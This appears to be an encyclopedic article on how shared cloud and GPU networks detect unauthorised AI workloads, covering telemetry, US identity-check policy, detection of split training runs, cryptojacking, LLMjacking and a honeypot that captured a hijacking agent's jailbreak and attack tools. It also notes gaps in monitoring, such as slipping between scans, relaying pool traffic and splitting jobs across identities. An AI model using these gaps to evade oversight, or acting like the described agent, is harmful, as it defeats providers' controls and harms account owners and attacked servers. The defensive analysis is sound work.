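# Security of shared public compute networks against unauthorised AI workloads

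## What shared public compute is and who can see what runs on it

Shared public compute is computing power that many unrelated people can use without owning the machines. For example, a start-up might rent a hundred processors for a week, a physicist might get hours on a national supercomputer, or a volunteer might lend out a home computer overnight. In each case one party owns the hardware and another chooses the software, so the owner has to decide how much to find out about other people's programs and how to keep out unauthorised software, including AI models that thieves or other AI systems have started.

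A compute provider is anyone who lets others run software on their machines, from a cloud company to an individual with one spare computer. A tenant is the customer or user whose software runs there, and a workload is the program or set of programs the tenant runs. Most machines that matter for AI contain GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that do many simple calculations at once.

### Four kinds of shared compute

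Commercial clouds are the largest kind of shared public compute. Amazon Web Services (AWS), for example, rents servers by the second or the hour to anyone with an account and a means of payment. Publicly funded research clusters, such as the LUMI supercomputer in Kajaani, Finland, give computing time to scientists who apply for it. Their users log in to a common system and queue their jobs.

In volunteer computing projects, the volunteers are the providers and the project is the tenant. Folding@home, for example, simulates how proteins fold by running its software on volunteers' computers. On a GPU marketplace such as Vast.ai, strangers rent machines from independent hosts, which may be professional data centres or private individuals. The company that runs the marketplace owns little or none of the hardware.

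AI work on these networks is mainly of two kinds, training and inference. Training makes or changes a model by working through large amounts of data and adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Inference runs the finished model to get answers and leaves the weights unchanged. It needs only a forward pass, the calculation that produces an output. Training also needs a backward pass to work out how the weights should change, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, according to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026). Both kinds of work are lawful on most shared networks.

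### The layers of a rented GPU server

How much a provider can learn about a workload depends on which layer of the system it observes. Confidential computing encrypts a tenant's memory while programs are running, so the provider cannot read it. Bare-metal rental also reduces what the provider can see, because the tenant gets a whole physical server and controls nearly all its software.

| Layer | What the provider can observe | What memory encryption hides | What bare-metal rental hides |
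|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Name, payment details, login addresses, hardware ordered, hours used | Nothing | Nothing |
| Container or virtual machine | Programs and data, if the provider looks inside | Data in memory | Everything inside |
| Hypervisor | Memory and processor activity of each virtual machine | Data in memory | The layer is absent |
| Host operating system | Running processes, GPU readings | Data in memory | The tenant controls the layer |
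| Firmware | Software versions, temperature, power | Not temperature or power | Little |
| Network | Volume, timing and addresses of traffic | Nothing | Only traffic inside the server |
| Power supply | Electricity per server or rack | Nothing | Nothing |

Account information is the only layer that every commercial provider has in full. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which drew on interviews with six commercial providers and the privacy policies of large and small ones, found that providers already hold personal and payment details, along with a billing record of what hardware each customer ordered and for how long. A customer can fake much of the personal information, but the billing record is very hard to falsify because the provider creates it. Identity rules determine how thoroughly a provider must check a customer's name.

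Inside the account, the tenant gets a container or a virtual machine. A container runs programs in an isolated space but shares the machine's operating system with other containers. A virtual machine imitates a complete computer and has its own operating system. The code and data inside would answer most questions about a workload, but providers mostly don't read them. According to Heim and colleagues, providers access customer data only with permission, to maintain the cluster, or when the law requires it.

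The hypervisor, the layer beneath virtual machines that keeps tenants apart, lets a provider inspect a virtual machine without the tenant's help. Google Cloud's Virtual Machine Threat Detection does this by scanning a running machine's memory when the machine starts and every 30 minutes after that, without pausing it. The service compares the memory with known fingerprints of cryptocurrency miners and checks whether anyone has tampered with the core of the operating system. It also scans copies of the disks for known malware at least daily. Fingerprint matching works well against miners because they contain recognisable code, but a thief who runs a language model may use exactly the same software as an honest customer, which leaves no fingerprint to match.

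AWS chose the opposite course. It says its Nitro System, the hardware and software beneath its virtual machines, has no mechanism for any person or system to log in to the host or read a customer's memory. This is less convenient when a rare fault can't be diagnosed remotely, because AWS has to reproduce it with the customer on separate hardware. Whether a provider can read a running tenant's memory therefore depends on design decisions, which differ between these two large clouds.

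Google's tenants can avoid its scanner by renting a Confidential VM, a virtual machine with encrypted memory, or a machine with an Arm-based processor, because the scanner works on neither. Google cannot scan a Confidential VM's memory whether the tenant is a hospital or a thief. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) points out that the cloud provider still controls the machine's setup, even though it cannot read the data inside. The protection does not extend to Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, because Google Cloud's *Supported configurations* rules out attaching them to a Confidential VM.

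*MaLV-OS* (2025) describes passthrough, which gives a virtual machine direct access to the physical GPU, as the most used technique in public clouds. With passthrough, the GPU's driver, the program that controls the chip and reports on it, runs inside the tenant's virtual machine, so the provider has to get its readings somewhere else.

With containers, the provider keeps control of the host operating system, which runs on the physical machine, and can use the driver there. The driver is the usual source of telemetry, meaning routine readings from hardware. Rahman and Tajdari use nine such signals, sampled once a second: how busy the processor and its memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the traffic to and from the rest of the server. None of them exposes code, weights or training data. Several teams have tried to measure how well such signals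 distinguish training from other work.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) warns that when tenants share a GPU, virtualisation obscures low-level telemetry and makes it hard to tell whose work produced a reading. Tenants can sometimes see the same telemetry as the provider. In a test in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026), an ordinary user inside a container with a slice of an NVIDIA A100 (10 GB of the card's 80 GB of memory) could read the power draw of the whole card. The test covered one machine with one configuration.

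When a provider rents out bare-metal servers, it runs neither the hypervisor nor the host operating system. AWS, for example, offers servers on which customers run their own hypervisor or none. Heim and colleagues note that detailed data on GPU activity is difficult to collect on such services.

The operator still has access below and around the operating system. Firmware is the software stored in a device's own chips, and a server usually has a small separate computer, the baseboard management controller, that manages it. NVIDIA's *Redfish APIs Support* describes how an administrator can use this controller to install new firmware on the GPUs and motherboard of one of its servers. The controller can also report physical readings without going through the tenant's software. A code contribution from an NVIDIA engineer to OpenBMC, an open-source project for such controllers, shows one reporting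 that a single GPU was drawing 27 watts. AWS's *Passive communications design* explains that the company can start, stop and reset a bare-metal server, which has no hypervisor, using a private link to the management controller together with a security chip.

The provider also controls the network, even under bare-metal rental. It can measure how much data goes in and out, and see which servers exchange data and when. Encryption hides the content of the traffic but not this information. Heim and colleagues expected very large training runs to show heavy, patterned traffic between servers and little exchange with the internet. Some network equipment, however, limits what providers can measure. *Collecting Infrastructure-Level Measures for Energy Analysis in Modern Computing Infrastructures* (2026) describes a research installation whose switches and gateways are closed appliances that cannot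 run measuring software, so the operators measure their power at the rack's power distribution unit instead.

Electricity use is the hardest signal to conceal, but it is also the least specific about what is running. A provider can measure it for each GPU, server or rack, and *TokenPowerBench* (2025) notes that readings get coarser further from the GPU. Very large training jobs are still easy to notice from a distance because their GPUs calculate almost in unison, pause to exchange results, and start again. *EasyRider* (2026) estimates that a job on 50,000 GPUs might draw 35 megawatts while calculating and 7 while communicating. Swings of this size reach the grid, and *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) describes how they would appear in a grid operator's readings.

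The absence of training pulses is only weak evidence that no one is training a model. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports a program that fills the pauses in training with dummy calculations to protect the electricity supply. It removed the pulses completely and reduced performance by less than 3 per cent. A high, steady load does not prove that someone is training a model either. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that power readings alone are not enough to distinguish training from a climate simulation or other heavy scientific computing.

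### Four ways a workload can be unauthorised

An unauthorised workload is one that the machine's owner, the account holder or the terms of use did not permit, whatever it computes. Most of the layers above give evidence of what kind of work is running, but not of whether it was permitted. Suppose a biology group is training a model on a research cluster, and a thief with the group's password runs the same program on the same data. The power curve and the traffic between servers would be the same in both cases, so even a perfect detector of AI training could not tell them apart.

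In the simplest case, someone steals a customer's password or access key and starts servers in the customer's name. Checking the identity on file again won't reveal the theft, because the identity is genuine and belongs to the victim. The useful evidence is activity that is unusual for that customer, such as a login from a new country or a sudden order for GPUs.

A paying customer who breaks the terms is a different case, because the account is his own and only his use of it is at fault. Rahman and Tajdari model this tenant as an opponent who controls his own programs but not the host operating system, the hypervisor or the hardware. He may disguise training as another kind of work, or split it among several providers so that none of them sees the whole.

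An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions towards a goal. It can exceed its instructions while using credentials that its operator gave it. In that case the customer is genuine and has paid, but may not have expected what the agent did. Whether the agent had permission depends on what its operator told it to do, which the provider will seldom know.

A dishonest host may run his own jobs on hardware that a tenant has paid for, copy the tenant's model, or send false readings to anyone who asks. Many security designs assume that the host follows the rules. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box*, for example, supposes a cloud that is curious but doesn't break the rules, because discovery would destroy its customers' trust. That assumption is fair for a large company but weaker for an unknown host on a marketplace. Rahman and Tajdari also consider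 an operator who hides work from a regulator, and conclude that the hardware itself must then prevent him from switching off or faking the readings. Attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement about its identity and the software it started with, is one attempt to get such assurance.

### Two calculations of scale

Much of the research on monitoring compute concerns the largest training runs. US Executive Order 14110, in force from October 2023 to January 2025, required developers to report any run of more than 10^26 operations (single calculations such as additions or multiplications). An NVIDIA H100 GPU running at roughly 40 per cent of its peak speed, at the 16-bit precision common in training, delivers 4 × 10^14 operations a second.

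- 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 GPU-seconds
- 2.5 × 10^11 ÷ 86,400 seconds in a day ≈ 2.9 million GPU-days
- 2.9 million ÷ 90 days ≈ 32,000 GPUs

Heim and colleagues estimate that the job needs around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, which implies about half the delivered speed. Both estimates require tens of thousands of GPUs for three months. Few customers of any provider can place an order that large, so the billing record alone would narrow the search to a few customers.

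Memory is the first limit on running a trained model. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 GB. An NVIDIA H200 GPU has 141 GB of memory, and a server with eight of them has 1,128 GB, so the model fits on one server with 128 GB left for processing requests. At two bytes per weight, it would need two such servers.

Running continuously at the speed assumed above, those eight GPUs would take about 990 years to perform 10^26 operations. At the 700 watts per GPU that the *EasyRider* estimate implies, they draw less than 6 kilowatts, compared with 35 megawatts for the large training job.

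Proposals for oversight often exclude small users because they target the most capable new models, which take huge amounts of compute to train. Heim and colleagues recommend filtering workloads by scale, which would exclude the vast majority of them. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, focus on the few developers who train on very large numbers of chips, for example more than 100,000 H100s. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider exempting data centres with few AI chips, but worry that developers could combine many small sites for one large training run. They also consider inference difficult to monitor, because inspectors would need to know about every running copy of a model.

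A filter of this sort, built for huge training runs, will miss a single server running a stolen model or a model that has copied itself there. Looking for unusual amounts of inference may not catch it either. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) finds it uncertain whether a cloud provider would notice even misuse that depends on heavy inference, such as searching code for vulnerabilities. Customers commonly rent eight GPUs and keep them busy, so a server running one copy of a model may not look unusual.

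## Identity checks on cloud customers in United States policy

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks are the steps a business takes to verify who its customers are. Banks use them to hinder money laundering. Since 2021 the United States government has tried to require cloud providers to make similar checks, first to stop foreign hackers from renting servers anonymously and later to learn who was training large AI models. As of late 2026, that general requirement does not appear to be in force. A narrower rule from November 2026 requires chip exporters to consider who will use the computing power of certain data centres abroad.

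### Two executive orders

On 19 January 2021 President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The order was about hacking and did not mention AI training. The resulting draft rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), describes how foreign attackers rented American servers to steal data or spy, then moved to new ones before investigators could trace them. Some went through foreign resellers, which buy cloud services and sell them on, and which might not record who their customers were.

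The Department asked for public comments in September 2021 and received 21, but published no draft for more than two years. In the meantime, on 30 October 2023, President Biden issued Executive Order 14110 on AI, which added two duties to the planned rules. Cloud providers would have to make sure that their foreign resellers also checked identities, and report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The initial threshold for these reports was 10^26 operations, the same as for developers reporting their own training runs.

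In a December 2023 comment to the Commerce Department, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, Heim and Egan (2023) argued that cloud access is in some ways easier to control than the chips themselves. An exporter who has sold a chip has little control over who uses it next, whereas a cloud provider can cut off a customer at any time and already measures how much each one uses. They recommended identity checks only for customers above a high compute threshold. They also advised the government to block specific organisations of concern, such as those already on its export blacklist, rather than whole countries.

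### What the 2024 proposal would have required

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, published the draft on 29 January 2024. It covered any US person or company that rents out computing power on which customers can run software of their own choice, including free trials and bare-metal servers. Foreign subsidiaries of US companies fell outside it. Each provider would have had to write and follow a customer identification programme, with these steps:

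1. Find out whether the customer is a US person, a term that includes citizens, permanent residents, US companies and anyone located in the country. For a company, the provider would also ask about its beneficial owners, meaning individuals who control it or own at least 25 per cent. If all of them were US persons, the identity rules would not apply any further.
2. Collect from every foreign customer and foreign owner a name, an address, the places of use, the means and source of payment, an email address and a telephone number. The provider would also log the internet address, date and time of each access to the account.
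3. Verify the identity before opening the account, using documents or other methods, until the provider has a reasonable belief that it knows who the customer is. The programme would also state when to refuse, restrict or close an account that fails the check.
4. Keep these records, including how it resolved any discrepancy, for two years after the account closes or the customer last uses it.
5. Make sure that foreign resellers run an equivalent programme, and drop within 30 days any reseller that it knows has not corrected its faults. US resellers would count as providers themselves, though they could adopt their supplier's programme.
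6. Certify the programme to the Department every year, and state how many foreign customers remain unverified and which tools it uses to detect large training runs.

A separate rule would have required providers to report a foreign customer's large AI training run within 15 days of the transaction or of learning about it. A foreign reseller would have had the same 15 days to tell its US supplier, which would have had to pass the report on within 30 days of the transaction. The report would have included the customer's details, the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, the type of chip and the precautions against theft of the trained model's weights.

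"Knowledge" in the draft included awareness of a high probability, which the Department could infer if a provider deliberately avoided the facts. A provider therefore could not have escaped the duty by refusing to look into an obviously suspicious order. The draft left the technical conditions for a reportable model to later rules, so that the Department could update them as AI changed. A job that did not meet those conditions at first would become reportable if the plan grew to meet them.

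Providers that ran a programme to detect abuse could also apply for an exemption from the identity checks, though not from the training reports. The programme would look for and respond to warning signs, such as unusual account activity or a complaint from a victim of identity theft. This alternative might have been better than the main rule at catching stolen accounts, which pass an identity check.

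### Objections to the proposal

Several people who commented in 2021 predicted that identity checks would fail because skilled attackers know how to evade them. The draft partly addressed this objection by requiring providers to recheck customers' details periodically, and login records can expose a customer whose connections don't match the address he gave. The draft offered less protection against foreigners posing as Americans, because the full checks applied only to foreign customers. For anyone who claimed to be a US person, the provider had to exercise "reasonable due diligence", which the draft left each firm to define.

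Cost was the other common complaint. The Bureau put the total at between about $270,000 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide because the Bureau didn't know how many of some 1,800 telecommunications resellers also sell cloud services. It assumed 20 minutes of staff time for each new customer. For a small provider with 100 new foreign accounts a year, the Bureau's lowest figures for checks, updates and certification add up to about $10,500 a year, after about $11,200 to study the rule and write a programme. The estimate is less convincing for the largest companies, because it assumed that each firm would need to check at most 1,000 new accounts a year. That seems low for the four companies that the Bureau believed dominate the market.

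The Bureau refused to exempt small providers as a group, arguing that attackers could use any unregulated firm to reach the wider network. Instead, it gave them flexibility by requiring only that each programme suit the provider's size and risks.

Commenters wanted any rule to comply with European and Californian data protection law. The draft allowed only employees who needed the records to access them, and left out national identity numbers because the Bureau thought verifying them would be burdensome and unnecessary. Providers would still have held more personal data about foreigners than before, and those records would have been worth stealing.

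How much more information cloud providers would have held about their customers depends on what they already collect. Commenters told the Bureau that providers had no common standard but normally asked for an email address and a means of payment. One company could therefore know almost nothing about a new customer with a working card, while another could have detailed records.

Some commenters also expected foreign customers to switch to non-American companies, because the draft would have let the Commerce Secretary bar or restrict accounts from a particular country or person. The Bureau responded by promising to weigh the damage to US providers before using the power. Heim and Egan opposed blanket bans on countries because they too thought customers might leave, and they urged the government to seek matching rules in other countries.

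### What is in force in late 2026

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, but Executive Order 13984 appears to remain in force. A presidential notice of March 2026 (Federal Register, 2026) lists both among the measures taken under the same national emergency over cyberattacks, and records only Executive Order 14110 as revoked. The identity checks on direct foreign customers are therefore still authorised by an executive order, while the reports on training runs and the checks by foreign resellers no longer are. The Department does not appear to have issued a final version of either set of requirements.

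Since then, policy has moved towards export controls. In May 2025 the Bureau warned that exporters could need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign cloud provider. This applied if the exporter knew that the provider would use the chips to train AI models for a company headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, and that the models would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The guidance explained how existing rules applied and did not require cloud providers to verify every customer's identity.

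Under the existing rules, the Bureau did not treat renting out computing power as an export, so a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could still use one in a third country. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Bureau require licences and impose penalties for remote use as well. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). It had still not passed the Senate in mid-November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*.

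The Bureau published an interim rule on 19 November 2026 without waiting for the bill. The rule takes effect while the public can still comment, and it covers remote use by controlling the supply of chips. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) sets out the main test. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will support a data centre that gives a large amount of computing power to companies that have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

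"A large amount" means more than 12 million units of Total Processing Performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An NVIDIA H100 reaches about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

- 1,000 × 16 = 16,000 units for each GPU
- 12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 GPUs

The limit is far below the tens of thousands of GPUs needed for a 10^26-operation run, but a single eight-GPU server uses only about 1 per cent of it. The rule also combines the capacity of linked data centres, so an operator can't avoid the limit just by using several buildings.

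Accounts differ on when the rule starts. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reported that the requirements would begin after 90 days. According to Legal 500's more detailed account, the rule took effect on publication and gives data centres already serving such customers 90 days to obtain a licence, which would be until 17 February 2027.

The rule makes some identity checks necessary, because an exporter or data centre has to find out where a customer's ultimate parent is based and whether the customer is renting on someone else's behalf. ABP Live, citing CNBC, reported that NVIDIA also had its own policy of not selling to customers who rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese firms. These checks concern nationality and large capacity. They do not verify the person behind an ordinary account, so they would not cover a thief using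 an American company's account.

### Four roles for a compute provider

The abandoned AI order was the test case for a broader plan by Heim and colleagues, who wanted compute providers to stand between AI developers and regulators. They compare this with air travel, where airlines check passengers' identities, keep records and refuse boarding when the rules require it. A provider would have four roles:

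- As a securer, it protects models, data and machines against theft and attack.
- As a record keeper, it keeps general information about who used how much computing power, which helps investigators after an incident.
- As a verifier, it checks customers' identities and some properties of their work, for instance whether a training run is above a reporting threshold.
- As an enforcer, it limits or cuts off customers who break the rules. It might refuse to run an unlicensed model, or shut down an AI system that spreads like a computer worm.

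The 2024 proposal would mainly have required providers to keep records and verify identities, and only for foreign customers. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend both duties to American customers who use enough compute to train the most advanced models, because a domestic developer could also build a dangerous model.

Heim and colleagues argue that cloud providers already have much of the information they would need. Providers keep account and billing records, and they monitor traffic between servers, data entering and leaving, and electricity use to look after their equipment. Some collect more detailed data on how busy each chip and its memory are. However, providers can't confirm what went into a model or whether its developer ran a required safety test without access to the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues hope that confidential computing will eventually let customers prove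 such facts without revealing the data.

Customers could evade this plan too by moving their work to countries with weaker oversight, so Heim and colleagues concede that it depends on many countries adopting it. They also expect foreign governments to object to an American scheme that monitors data centres worldwide. Of the four roles, enforcement is the most directly relevant to rogue software, but a provider can shut down a worm-like AI system only after recognising it.

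### Large jobs split among accounts or providers

A reporting threshold gives developers who want to avoid attention a reason to keep each job below it. Compute structuring means splitting or altering a large job to stay under the threshold. The name comes from finance, where people split a large payment into smaller ones so that no bank reports it. A developer might run the parts one after another, run them at the same time across several accounts or providers, or disguise AI training as other work.

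Heim and Egan suggested that providers share information about customers who come close to the threshold. Providers could protect commercial secrets by using private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists.

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) describes a fuller method. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten providers can host the training of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, and that these providers know who their customers are, measure each job and report the large ones to each other or to a regulator. They also assume that developers want to finish training within about 18 months. They therefore count the method as successful if avoiding detection would stretch training to three years or more,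 because the model would be out of date by then.

Each provider first classifies its own jobs by comparing three quantities with fixed limits: total operations, operations per second, and the rate at which servers exchange data. A job that exceeds all three limits is classed as training, and one that exceeds only one or two as potential training. If the legal threshold is 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24 for a single job, so that providers still notice the parts of a larger run.

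The second step combines a customer's suspicious jobs if they follow one another, or if they run at the same time and exchange a lot of data. If the total number of operations or the combined speed is too high, the customer's work goes to an inspector.

Seferis and Fist conclude that this would catch every form of splitting they list except training in separate parts that hardly communicate. In the experiments they cite, researchers cut the communication about 500-fold, but with models of at most 1 billion weights and only four servers of eight GPUs each. For a frontier model, Seferis and Fist expect that even a 1,000-fold cut would leave regular exchanges large enough to notice. They also argue that disguising a training job would not bring it below the limits, because a developer can add fake activity but cannot remove the calculations the job needs.

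Seferis and Fist did not test the method on real jobs, so nobody knows how many split runs it would miss or how many honest customers it would flag. If a provider wrongly classifies a job as harmless in the first step, the second step never counts it. They reduce this risk by treating a job as suspicious when it exceeds any one limit, but a weather forecast on a large cluster could easily do that too. They accept the extra inspections because few customers work at such a scale. How well a provider can classify jobs from hardware readings is a separate experimental question.

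The assumption that cloud providers know who their customers are is weaker than it looks. Seferis and Fist write that providers already have to verify customers, and that the data providers hold includes names, billing addresses, card details, internet addresses and device identifiers. The Bureau's commenters described much less uniform practice, and the US rule that would have set a common standard is still a draft. The second step adds up each customer's jobs, so it can miss a run divided among several false or borrowed identities unless someone links them.

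The checks are designed to exclude small workloads. A speed limit that made 10^26 operations take three years would be about 10^18 operations a second, or roughly 2,600 H100s at the speed they normally achieve in training. An eight-GPU server reaches about 0.3 per cent of that. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that anyone can cheaply remove the safety training from a model whose weights are public, using far too little compute to trigger an alarm. Heim and Egan proposed that the government also collect figures every six months on how much compute each region rents below the threshold. Those figures might reveal a surge in demand from one country, but they would not reveal a single server rented with a stolen password.

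## Theft of commercial cloud computing

A thief who gets into a cloud account can use processors, electricity and a network connection at someone else's expense. For years, thieves usually used them to mine cryptocurrency, a process in which computers compete to earn new coins by solving numerical puzzles. From 2024 researchers also documented thieves using AI models that other people paid for, and by 2026 Google was reporting intruders who ran AI work on machines in their victims' accounts. Providers built several of their detectors to find miners, and some of these don't detect unauthorised AI workloads.

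### PurpleUrchin

The operators of the PurpleUrchin campaign opened free accounts in bulk, rather than breaking into other people's, and mined cryptocurrency with the small amount of computing time included in each. Sysdig, a cloud security company, described the campaign in October 2022 and called the method freejacking. It found more than 30 accounts on GitHub, which stores and tests program code, 2,000 on Heroku, which runs web applications, and 900 on Buddy, which tests and publishes software.

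Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published a much larger count in January 2023. It examined more than 250 GB of the operators' data and identified over 130,000 accounts on several platforms, including Heroku, GitHub and the hosting company Togglebox. At the campaign's peak in November 2022, the operators' software opened three to five GitHub accounts a minute. GitHub asked new users to pass a CAPTCHA, a picture puzzle meant to stop automated sign-ups, but the software sometimes passed it by measuring the colours in each picture.

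Sysdig estimated that each free GitHub account cost GitHub $15 a month, and that accounts elsewhere cost their providers $7 to $10. At those rates, a provider would lose more than $100,000 for the operators to mine one coin of Monero, a popular cryptocurrency. Monero then sold for roughly $150 a coin, so the provider would lose several hundred dollars for each dollar the operators earned. The $100,000 figure is a calculation, not a recorded loss, and the operators were actually mining less valuable coins. Sysdig suggested that the campaign might be practice for something more profitable, or preparation for an attack on one of those currencies.

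Unit 42 also found unpaid bills, including one of $190, and concluded that the operators had used stolen or fake payment cards. They used paid services until the provider demanded payment, then abandoned the account. Unit 42 called this tactic "Play and Run".

Some providers had decided to restrict free computing before Sysdig's report, in response to free-account abuse in general. In May 2021 GitLab, a competitor of GitHub, began requiring new users to provide a payment card for free computing time. In August 2022 Heroku announced that it would end its free plans that November, citing the effort it spent on fraud and abuse. A card requirement makes each false account more expensive, but PurpleUrchin's operators had cards that worked for long enough to get past this check. The identity checks that the US government proposed in 2024 would also have covered free trials, but only for foreign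 customers.

### How providers detect miners

Google's Virtual Machine Threat Detection, the scanner that reads a virtual machine's memory from the hypervisor, looks for the mining program itself. It works in four steps:

1. The hypervisor gives the scanner access to the memory from outside, so an intruder who controls the virtual machine cannot switch the scanner off.
2. The scanner calculates hashes, which are short fingerprints of data, from the programs in memory. It compares them with the hashes of known mining software.
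3. It also searches the memory for patterns typical of mining, such as fixed numbers that a mining calculation needs. This can catch a miner whose author has changed the program enough to alter its hash.
4. If either test finds a match, Google reports it to the customer, who has to investigate and stop the machine.

Scanning memory has an advantage over searching the disk, because a thief can store a miner in encrypted or compressed form but has to unpack it to run it. In 2023 Google was confident enough in its detection to offer some paying customers up to $1 million in credits for mining it missed. However, a miner that starts and stops between the half-hourly scans would escape detection.

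A provider can also look for signs of mining in network traffic. A single computer seldom earns a coin, so most miners join a mining pool, a server that divides the puzzles among many machines and shares the income. The miner has to stay in contact with the pool to fetch puzzles and return answers, so the provider can check the addresses its machines contact against a list of known pools. This also works on bare-metal servers and machines with encrypted memory, whether a thief or an AI agent started the miner. A careful thief can hide the pool's address by sending the traffic through his own relay server.

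Outsiders can also use mining pools to measure a theft. In the EleKtra-Leak campaign of 2023, thieves automatically copied public code from GitHub and searched it for AWS access keys that developers had left there by mistake. Unit 42 watched the thieves' pool from 30 August to 6 October and counted 474 miners that might have been AWS machines under their control. It could not work out the thieves' earnings because they mined Monero, which hides payments.

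Quota requests can expose a thief before he has used much computing power. A quota limits how much of a resource an account may use, such as eight GPUs in one region. New accounts often have a GPU quota of zero, and a customer who needs more has to ask. The provider can then check whether the account has used GPUs before, whether it normally works in that region, and whether someone has just logged in from an unfamiliar address. A thief can avoid this check by staying within the existing quota, or by spreading his machines over many accounts, as PurpleUrchin did.

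A billing alarm sends the customer a message when the provider's running estimate of the month's charges passes a chosen share of the customer's budget. A more elaborate version estimates the account's normal spending and reports sudden increases. On the large clouds, an ordinary budget alert does not stop the machines. It can also arrive late. AWS, for example, typically updates its budget figures every 8 to 12 hours. Free accounts have no bill to watch, so the provider has to look for groups of accounts that behave alike.

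### Theft of access to AI models

A thief doesn't need a GPU to use an AI model that someone else is already running. He can send it requests with a stolen key, and the key's owner pays. Sysdig, which coined the name LLMjacking for this, defines it as the unauthorised use of cloud-hosted language models through stolen credentials, programming interfaces or exposed endpoints (network addresses where programs accept requests).

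A thief who steals a machine has more control than one who steals access to a model. He can install a model of his choice, including one whose safety training has been removed, and keep his requests private. If he steals only access, the victim or a model company still runs the model and may log every request, refuse some of them or block the key.

Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking*, from September 2024, reports that thieves at first used models that were already available in a stolen account, but within months were trying to switch on models that the customer had never used. Some wanted free access for themselves, while others sold it to people whom a model company had banned or who lived in countries under sanctions.

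Wiz's *LLMjacking via Laravel exploitation* describes a script that checks whether stolen credentials are valid and which AI services they open, but sends no queries to the models, most likely to avoid detection. A billing alarm would miss this stage because it incurs no charges. The provider's account activity log might still show permission checks for several AI services in quick succession.

The best-known cost figures are estimates of possible losses. Sysdig first modelled a worst case of $46,000 a day, and by September 2024 it had raised the possible cost to more than $100,000 a day for the most advanced models. At the lower rate, a thief could spend $23,000 during a 12-hour delay in a billing alarm. Google Threat Intelligence Group's later paper *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), written with Google's incident-response business Mandiant, puts victims' fraudulent cloud bills in the hundreds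 of thousands.

Attackers can sometimes use a model that runs on its owner's server without stealing a key. Ollama, a popular program for running models this way, requires no password by default, so if the owner connects the server to the open internet, anyone who finds it can use the model. Sysdig cites independent researchers who found roughly 175,000 such servers in more than 130 countries. The attacker uses the owner's electricity and processing time, but the owner isn't billed for each request.

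### Symantec's honeypot

Security researchers study these thieves with honeypots, decoy systems built to attract attacks. The security company Symantec set up a honeypot that looked like an unprotected AI service. In the summer of 2026, the honeypot received the complete instructions of an AI agent designed by its operators to run on other people's models. Symantec published the results on 21 October.

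Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* describes how the operators' software works. The software first finds a model that accepts requests from strangers, which is easy to automate because most AI tools use the same request format. It then sends the model instructions and descriptions of about 74 tools for tasks such as scanning the internet, breaking into web servers and copying databases.

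The model chooses the next action and the agent's software carries it out against another target. The instructions allowed up to 100,000 steps without human approval. They also contained a jailbreak (text meant to get around a model's safety training) that described reading other people's passwords and keys as ordinary programming work.

Punto Informatico's *Agente Skynet installa cryptominer e ruba credenziali* distinguishes two groups of victims in this scheme, the model's owner, who pays for the agent's planning, and the owners of other servers, who lose their data and have miners installed on their machines. The older detectors could still help the server owners if their machines were in a cloud. However, a mining script that reached the honeypot a day later seemed to target servers for home and office cameras, which no cloud provider would be monitoring.

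The honeypot recorded more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of internet addresses. Most came from people or programs looking for usable models, trying stolen keys or searching for files that might contain passwords. Strangers are therefore likely to find unprotected AI services.

The total counts only requests to Symantec's own decoy, so it does not measure the number of victims or attackers. One scanner can send thousands of requests, and operators change addresses to avoid blocks. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* notes that Symantec did not give the number of attackers or of servers they broke into. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* adds that the honeypot did not run the attackers' tools, so the study could not show how far the agent would have got towards the 100,000-step limit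 in the instructions.

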